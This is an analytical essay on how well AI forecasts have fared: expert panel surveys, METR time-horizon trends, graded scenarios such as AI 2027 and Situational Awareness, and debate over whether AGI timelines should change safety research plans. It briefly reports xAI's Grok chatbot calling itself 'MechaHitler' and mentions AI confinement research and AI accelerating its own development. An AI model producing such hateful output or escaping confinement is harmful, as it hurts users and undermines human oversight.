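The people who forecast 2025 for AI Digest did much better. They could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and across the seven questions in the table above, about 78% of the 906 valid intervals contained the result. Fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may have understood probability better than the rest. They were also forecasting only one year ahead. Their intervals were about right or a little too wide for most of the benchmarks, but only 58% of the revenue intervals contained the true figure.

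### A Millennium Prize problem, solved but not resolved

Some questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already look different in hindsight. In August and September 2025, the panel asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

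LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within a year or so. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

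Despite this, the panel's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as no. Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Its conditions include publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. The institute took seven years to award its only previous prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would push a decision on Navier–Stokes to 2033, and even the question for 2030 would resolve as no. The institute could act sooner, since its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole power to change or interpret the rules.

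Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as no, his Brier score will be 0.0004, and someone who gave the median answer of 10% will get 0.01. Someone who correctly expected AI to solve a problem by 2027 but overlooked the rule and answered 90% will get 0.81, the worst score of the three, despite having the best forecast of AI's mathematical ability.

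The forecasters' explanations are more useful here than the scores will be. According to LEAP, people with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year to a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which reporters later identified as Navier–Stokes. Many people with low forecasts cited the prize rules, but others argued that current AI couldn't make the "deep conceptual breakthroughs" required, or that such problems had resisted mathematicians for too long. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company got there first. The sceptics were right about the rules but wrong about AI, and a score can't show which of their reasons held up.

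The wording of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) creates a similar problem. The question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Some of them may have expected AI to take that long, while others may have expected the journals to be slow or people to be involved in the proof.

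### Time horizons at the end of 2026

The panel's questions about time horizons had simpler criteria, but AI became too capable for the test. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among the public.

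Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that the panel expected to take more than eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the experts' forecast. Their forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months, but it had recently been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Starting from 1.5 hours, the four-month trend gives 6.4 hours by the end of December. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament had the same weakness, as a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted slower progress than extrapolating the trend would have.

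The size of the panel's error is hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. It solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. So the real 80% horizon is almost certainly well above 3.5 hours, but the official number could depend on which tasks METR uses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

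Even the earlier numbers were uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and would all move by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of how long people take were all off by as much as individual people differ. A question about the doubling time would therefore have been a fairer test than one about the number of hours.

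Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but she still underestimated AI progress in 2026. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. She gave a 20% chance that it would be above roughly 40 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the true time horizon would probably pass 100 hours by December, though she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure it.

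### Why people who agree about next year differ by decades

People with short timelines did not forecast 2025 more accurately than people with longer ones, though we might expect them to if they understood AI better. On the AI Digest survey's benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, people who expected the "every task" milestone by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI calculated that a gap this large would appear about 39% of the time even if the groups were equally good at forecasting.

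The people with short timelines did tend to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI points out that someone can have a long timeline without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about what benchmarks show. A timeline depends on both how fast AI is improving and how much improvement AGI requires, and next year's benchmark results test only the first.

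Arithmetic helps show what kind of disagreement could put two AGI forecasts decades apart. Suppose two people agree that the time horizon is 3 hours today, and that AGI will arrive when the horizon reaches some much higher level. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon required for AGI | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
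| 1 working year | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | 5.3 years | 16.0 years |
| 10,000 working years | 22.7 | 7.6 years | 22.7 years |

If the current trend continues, raising the requirement 10,000-fold adds less than five years. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by only about six months. So people who agree about the current trend but still differ by decades must disagree about something else. One of them may expect the trend to slow later, or may think no score on these tasks would be enough for AGI.

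The forecasters with short timelines also take the second possibility seriously. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

There are good reasons to doubt that the tasks measure what matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to specify. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of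 the six, including the top two on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing METR-style time horizons, which Naam estimates from benchmark scores, with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

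A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If AI's abilities on real work also doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that these abilities are growing much more slowly than benchmark results, and that the gap is widening. If this is right, someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong by decades about AGI. However, the evidence so far covers only a few months, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations.

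Cotra gives a reason to expect the opposite. Most projects that take a team months may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies acting as managers and others doing the shorter tasks. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

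Extrapolation also calls for care because equal proportional increases in task length can differ in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows yet whether going from a week to ten weeks will be easy or hard.

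These disagreements explain how the panel's experts could have a median of 2050 for AGI while *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers. The two groups forecast different milestones, and the experts answered six months earlier, but both had seen METR's charts.

### What a short-range record can support

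A forecaster's short-range record is evidence about the assumptions it tested. If their timeline depends on those assumptions, a bad record should change it, by an amount that depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose someone thinks that AGI requires ten more doublings of the time horizon, at seven months each, which is a wait of nearly six years. If today's horizon turns out to be twice as long as they thought, they need one fewer doubling, and their date should move seven months earlier. If the horizon turns out to double every four months, their expected wait should fall to a little over three years.

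Someone who expects AGI in 2050 because robots will be slow to build, or because AI will lack judgement, has no reason to make either change. But if they also predicted that benchmarks would stall, the last few years should make them less confident.

The record supports some practical habits more firmly. The median of a group usually beats its members, and anyone who forecasts slower progress than the current trend should be able to explain why. Forecasts of revenue and other effects on the world also need wider intervals than forecasts of benchmarks. But the record gives little support for trusting the long-range views of people who do well on short-range questions, which Sempere called a "Faustian bargain". Neither the 2022 tournament nor the AI Digest survey found that accurate forecasters leaned towards one side.

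To find out whether Lifland or Erdil is closer to the truth, forecasters would need to answer more questions about real work, such as how long a project AI can finish inside a company without help. Lifland and colleagues have started to move in this direction. Besides time horizons, their August model can use AI companies' revenue or how much AI speeds up software engineers to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive.

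The 2022 tournament will provide another test when its next questions resolve in 2030. Several are about AI's wider effects, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view the long-term risks differently from those who don't.

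## Graded scenarios: checking a detailed story against events

Short-range questions mostly test one quantity at a time. A scenario connects many quantities in a single dated story, so people can check the early chapters before the later ones are due. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI models take over its coding and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

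The stated goal of *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy". Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, Lifland put the scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning he gave roughly an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. He expected events to fall behind the scenario, so the useful thing to measure is how far behind they fall.

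Kokotajlo had written a detailed scenario before, in the 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, another co-author, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the post's date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. The post also got some things wrong, and Kokotajlo has since conceded that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared. One accurate scenario is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because people forget the scenarios that turned out wrong.

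### Measuring the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) describes a method in which forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the remaining dates to match.

That relative speed is the pace of progress. If AI takes six months to reach a level that it reaches after three months in the scenario, the pace is 50%. An event that comes m months after the start of the scenario should then take

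m / pace

months in reality. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 32 months after April 2025. At a pace of 65%, 21 months becomes 32 and 32 months becomes 49, so this takeoff would run from about December 2027 to May 2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. Allowing for that in its model moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

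The 65% figure summarises 15 numerical predictions about 2025. Benchmarks were behind schedule and revenue was slightly ahead. Some of the comparisons, including one that the group judged only in words, were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
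| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group considers most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but admits that some were easy. For example, its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out. Other predictions are hard to grade. In the scenario, no incidents in 2025 are as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, but a footnote limits this to incidents that users didn't provoke. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of its behaviour but not all of it, and the group can't decide whether the incident counts.

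In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post saying that the pace now looked more like 75%. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. They thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They thought the mid-2026 chapter was less accurate because, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

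These estimates lead to quite different dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins (January 2027 in the scenario) | Takeoff ends (December 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

### Where judgement enters

The February grade depends on how the group averages its predictions. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting them equally gives computing power nearly half the weight. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because its main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but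 using the median of 84% instead of 65% would move the end of the takeoff 11 months earlier.

The group also lowered its estimate of where one of its metrics stood in early 2025. The metric is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, and the lower starting point is the main reason the group scored its pace at only 17% in February. Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by 15% at the start and 35% a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 0% and 20%. The speedup has grown by 20 percentage points, as predicted. But if the scenario's speedup rises in a straight line, it reaches 20% after only three months. The real speedup took a year to get there, so the measured pace is 25%. Kokotajlo says something similar happened here, with the slope about right but the whole line too high.

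By August the group had dropped some predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. This makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now. But SWE-bench had been one of the slowest metrics, so dropping it raises the average, while dropping the compute predictions probably lowers it. An assessment of the forecasters' record should include both.

The largest error in August was the scenario's prediction that AI would become a much bigger concern for voters. The survey that the group had chosen as its measure showed no progress toward this. Lifland and colleagues wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago. A commenter replied that the group mostly hears from people who are unusually interested in AI, and trusted the survey more. Another objection is that public concern doesn't belong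 in the calculation, because AI doesn't improve faster when voters worry about it. Removing it would raise the calculated pace.

The score for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, which is roughly on schedule. Compared with the curve the group had shown people, it was growing at only 0.66 times the expected pace, or about a third slower than predicted. The two figures differ because the group's graph contained an error.

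This metric may soon be impossible to grade. At the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under the old model, and about a year under a newer one. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that AI's abilities in this area "are getting harder to measure".

### titotal's critique of the timeline model

The mistake in the graph was one of many problems that titotal, a computational physicist, had found in the timeline model in June 2025. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches a threshold. Lifland set this at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, another modeller, set it at six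 weeks.

The modellers gave 40% to 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On this curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

This can never exceed 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tried starting the full model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got a median of 2035. The effect is even clearer if we leave out the extra speedup that the model adds for AI helping with research:

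| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed to reach ten working years | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On this curve, an AI that could barely do anything would reach superhuman coding only eight months later than one that could already do 15-minute tasks. titotal acknowledges that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation over a short period. But using such a curve requires strong evidence, and titotal didn't find any.

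titotal had several other objections:

- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was already about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%.
- The more complicated version of the model seemed to use a curve fitted to results on the benchmark RE-Bench. In fact the code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
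- METR had only 11 data points. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, and these put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

The modellers accepted in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the model had errors, and they paid titotal $500 for finding some of them. Fixing a bug in how the model calculated AI's speedup of research moved the median about nine months later and made the backward run look much better. Lifland's median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the modellers made all the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones of their own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

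They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that point with finite computing power, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that tasks taking 1,000 years and 2,000 years require much the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes, so the later doublings should be easier. This is a decent argument for some kind of acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time, or that the acceleration has already begun.

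The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and prefers plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid relying on some timeline. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is implicitly betting on what the world will look like when they graduate. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

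That seems right as long as people don't assume the model is accurate because it is precise. The corrections moved the median by 27 months, while a pace of 90% rather than 65% moves the start of the takeoff by only nine months.

The group's newer models rely less on time horizons. In the simplest one, from August 2026, the amount by which AI speeds up coding (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But the current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4, which would give September 2027, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which would give May 2029 at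 the earliest.

### Outside grades of *AI 2027*

People outside the group have judged the same data differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from October 2025, concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, so the scenario was late by "weeks, not months". Commenters pointed out that the forecasts were only four or five months old, so a one-month delay meant that progress was taking 20% to 25% longer. At that rate, the events predicted for January 2027 would happen around June.

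Other commenters graded the scenario less favorably. One calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by 12 points in six months, a third slower than the 15 points in five months that the scenario predicted. The same commenter noticed that the post had graded an OSWorld forecast using a revised version of the test, and estimated that progress on the original was 46% slower than predicted.

Even the SWE-bench scores depend on what the grader counts. The post gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, while the AI Futures Project uses 74.5%, apparently because the higher score comes from making several attempts and choosing the best. If 72% is a fair starting point for both, the model had made 62% of the predicted gain by the higher score and 19% by the lower.

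A year later the scenario looked better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's overall verdict isn't independent because it uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate of 70% to 90%.

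Comparisons like these are more informative than grading a scenario alone. One of the best would be a comparison with FutureSearch (2025). FutureSearch helped produce the original timelines forecast but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Both forecasts use the same milestone and starting date, so the date when superhuman coders arrive will show which was closer.

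### The scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In it he predicts AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an arms race between the US and China. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner treats AGI as both a dated forecast and a political event, and expects the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

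For *How did Leopold do* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's main claims and Gemini look for mistakes. In March 2026 the clearest miss was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. A commenter replied that this wasn't bad with three months left. When revenue is growing quickly, a grade can change completely in a few months. By July, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them, so the prediction was no longer a miss if their revenues count together.

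Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fade as companies guarded their secrets. The very best models are still proprietary, but the best open models are only some months behind. Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on secrecy giving the US a lasting advantage, and a lead of a few months hardly provides one.

Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, found that eight predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true by May 2026, including the shortage of electric power, and that eight about political economy had turned out false. Dubach concludes that a vivid story with specific dates works well for things that follow regular trends, such as investment and the returns to computing power, and badly for elections and political coalitions. The perfect split is probably partly due to how Dubach chose and grouped the predictions. Still, *AI 2027* has the same weakness, since its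 worst misses in August 2026 were about Chinese policy and public opinion.

### What early accuracy shows about the later steps

Accurate predictions for 2025 are evidence for the rest of *AI 2027* only if people who reject the rest would have predicted something different for that year. Several commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that they would have. One thought that even a hardcore sceptic would have made similar forecasts for 2025. Another said their expectations would not differ from the scenario until early 2027, when a model called Agent-2 nearly automates AI research.

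Suppose someone gives the scenario's later steps a 20% chance of happening. They think the first year had an 80% chance of matching the scenario about as closely as it did if those steps are coming, and a 60% chance if they aren't. The first year should then raise their probability for the later steps only to 25%.

A detailed story also tends to run fast, even if every step in it is reasonable. Suppose a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 2 months, a 30% chance of taking 4 months and a 20% chance of taking 10 months. A story that gives each step its most likely time takes 10 months. But the average total is 21 months, and the chance that every step takes only 2 months is about 3%. Commenters raised this problem, and Lifland answered that the group hadn't always chosen the most likely event, because it also wanted the whole trajectory to be plausible.

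Sceptics can also underestimate the pace of AI progress. *My AI predictions for 2027* includes the prediction that AI still won't produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of that year, except by accident. Lifland agreed with that prediction. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 makes it look wrong, 15 months before the deadline.

In February the AI Futures Project guessed that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The most relevant evidence would be about whether AI was speeding up its own development, which drives the later part of the scenario. METR published some evidence on this in November.

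### METR's report and the authors' new dates

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR used an Anthropic index that combines many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Counting only that share, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use for the acceleration due to AI.

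In *AI 2027*, AI's contribution reaches this level five months later, in about April 2027. On this measure alone, real progress covered the scenario's first 24 months in 19 months, a pace of 126%. Uplift, a closely related but not identical quantity, scored 17% in February. The contrast shows how risky it is to assume that the pace will stay constant.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the total speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's contribution between 1.08 and 2.5. The 80% is a guess, and the public version of the report leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, like METR's time-horizon tasks.

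Even so, well-informed readers took the report seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report.

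The report also led the scenario's authors to revise their forecasts. Their timelines had lengthened during 2025, and by February 2026 Lifland's median for fully automated coding was in the early 2030s. In April the AI Futures Project moved his and Kokotajlo's dates earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November all the authors said it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

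These earlier dates are compatible with events moving more slowly than the scenario. Someone who expected events to move at half the scenario's speed, and then measured 75%, should move their forecast earlier.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is the correct way to update if the model was right and an unlikely thing happened, but if the model was wrong, the remaining simulations may be wrong in the same ways. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

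If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the original model's median of August 2027 will look impressive even though it came partly from a bug, and the corrected model's median of November 2029 will look worse.

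## Arguments over whether the date should change research priorities

Lifland's forecasts moved several years earlier between February and November 2026. A researcher who rewrote a five-year plan after every change like this would not get the planned work done, but ignoring every change might mean finishing it too late. People who work on AI safety have argued for over a decade about which forecasts, if any, should change their plans.

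### Constantin's case for planning around the date

*AI timelines and strategies* (Constantin, 2015) gives the simplest argument for planning around the date. Suppose a basic research programme on AI safety takes 10 to 20 years. If strong AI is 10 years away, the programme is nearly pointless because it will finish too late. If strong AI is more than 100 years away, the programme can wait. If it is about 50 years away, researchers should start now.

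Constantin then considered what people should do if strong AI almost certainly wouldn't come in the 2020s, a view she considered closer to the mainstream in computer science. Interest in AI had boomed about every 15 years and then collapsed. She therefore expected at least one more collapse before strong AI, and thought that a company that didn't exist yet would probably build it. On that assumption, influencing the leading companies of 2015 wasn't particularly important. It was better to do basic research and get it into textbooks, so that the students of 2050 would learn it.

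No collapse has happened so far. Constantin used Google as an example of a company that was unlikely to stay on top for 50 years. It is still one of the leaders, although OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist when she wrote. Anyone who followed her long-range advice would have paid too little attention to Google. The advice was reasonable if strong AI was far away, so this supports her main point that a plan can be good for one timeline and bad for another.

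### Why 10 years and 30 years might lead to the same plan

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, takes nearly the opposite view. John Wentworth, the safety researcher who posts under that name, starts with how long it takes to put an idea into practice. He estimates that a competent team could take the best existing idea for alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), then build it, test it and deploy it within 18 months. It would probably take less than six, but software projects tend to overrun. So unless AGI might come within 18 months, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether it is 10 years away or 30.

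Decisions about recruiting and mentoring have a longer time limit. A brilliant student might need three to five years of study before making any important progress, while an experienced researcher can contribute now but may not improve much. If AGI is more than about five years away, Wentworth thinks the field should invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring.

| When AGI is expected | What Wentworth's argument implies |
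|---|---|
| Within 18 months | Build and deploy the best existing idea |
| In 18 months to 5 years | Look for better ideas, and prefer recruits who can contribute now |
| In more than 5 years | Look for better ideas, and train people who need years of study |

Wentworth accepts that the difference between 10 and 100 years could matter a great deal for humanity's chances of survival, but he thinks it changes few decisions. If so, forecasters may be putting too much work into predicting the date. According to *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, people have spent at least dozens of person-years on the subject. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggests that the subject attracts so much interest because the date decides for many people whether to work on AI safety at all, and these people greatly outnumber the researchers choosing between projects.

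Constantin and Wentworth disagree mainly about how long useful research takes. A date affects a plan only if it falls near the time when some project would produce results. Whether the date is 10 or 30 years away determines whether to start a 20-year programme, but it doesn't affect an 18-month project. A commenter called sudo asked what would follow if putting an idea into practice took five years. Wentworth replied that he would then care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100.

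sudo thought that some valuable research does need a long time, such as work on defining what an agent is. Other work, such as better ways of confining an AI, might only buy a few weeks but would be ready sooner. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar choice. A company that needs an impressive demonstration soon will use special road markings and hand-written rules for awkward cases, while one with more time will build a system that can learn to drive anywhere.

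Wentworth replied that the best foundational research solves problems that block many approaches at once, so it becomes useful long before a whole research programme is complete. His work on abstraction began as theory about agents but might help people understand what happens inside today's models. He doubts that research is on the right track if it would help only one distant plan.

Even research that pays off in small steps can come too late to influence how AI is built. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, notes that scientists worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their first designs. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably exists already. In that case, he would advise against starting a research career that needs five years to produce anything. His limit for some career decisions is therefore about ten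 years, twice as long as Wentworth's.

### Dates as a clue to what kind of AI arrives

The date may also matter indirectly. Daniel Paleka objected that whether AGI comes within 10 years or in 10 to 30 years is closely related to whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Methods for understanding what happens inside a transformer might fail completely on a different design.

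Wentworth agreed that the design matters, and said people should therefore forecast it directly instead of using the date as a substitute. He thinks the design affects the date and not the other way round. Adam Jermyn gave a counterexample in which a delay would change the design. If the world lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to invent more efficient designs.

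If there is a 5% chance each year that a new design replaces the transformer, the transformer has an 86% chance of lasting three more years but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty. Developing a tool that works only on transformers would then be a fairly safe choice if AGI were three years away and a poor one if it were twenty years away. Wentworth had said that he would probably accept a version of this argument, in which the time today's design needs to reach AGI affects whether another design gets there first.

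Thane Ruthenis warned that forecasting the design directly also has a drawback, because good evidence about which design will succeed would show AI companies what to build.

### When a modest chance is enough

Wentworth conceded that dates matter if there is a "nontrivial probability" of AGI within about 18 months. At the time, most forecasters were very confident that there wasn't, but this exception has become much more important since 2022. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Even Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, gives it about a 20% chance within five years, which is soon enough to affect Wentworth's decisions about training.

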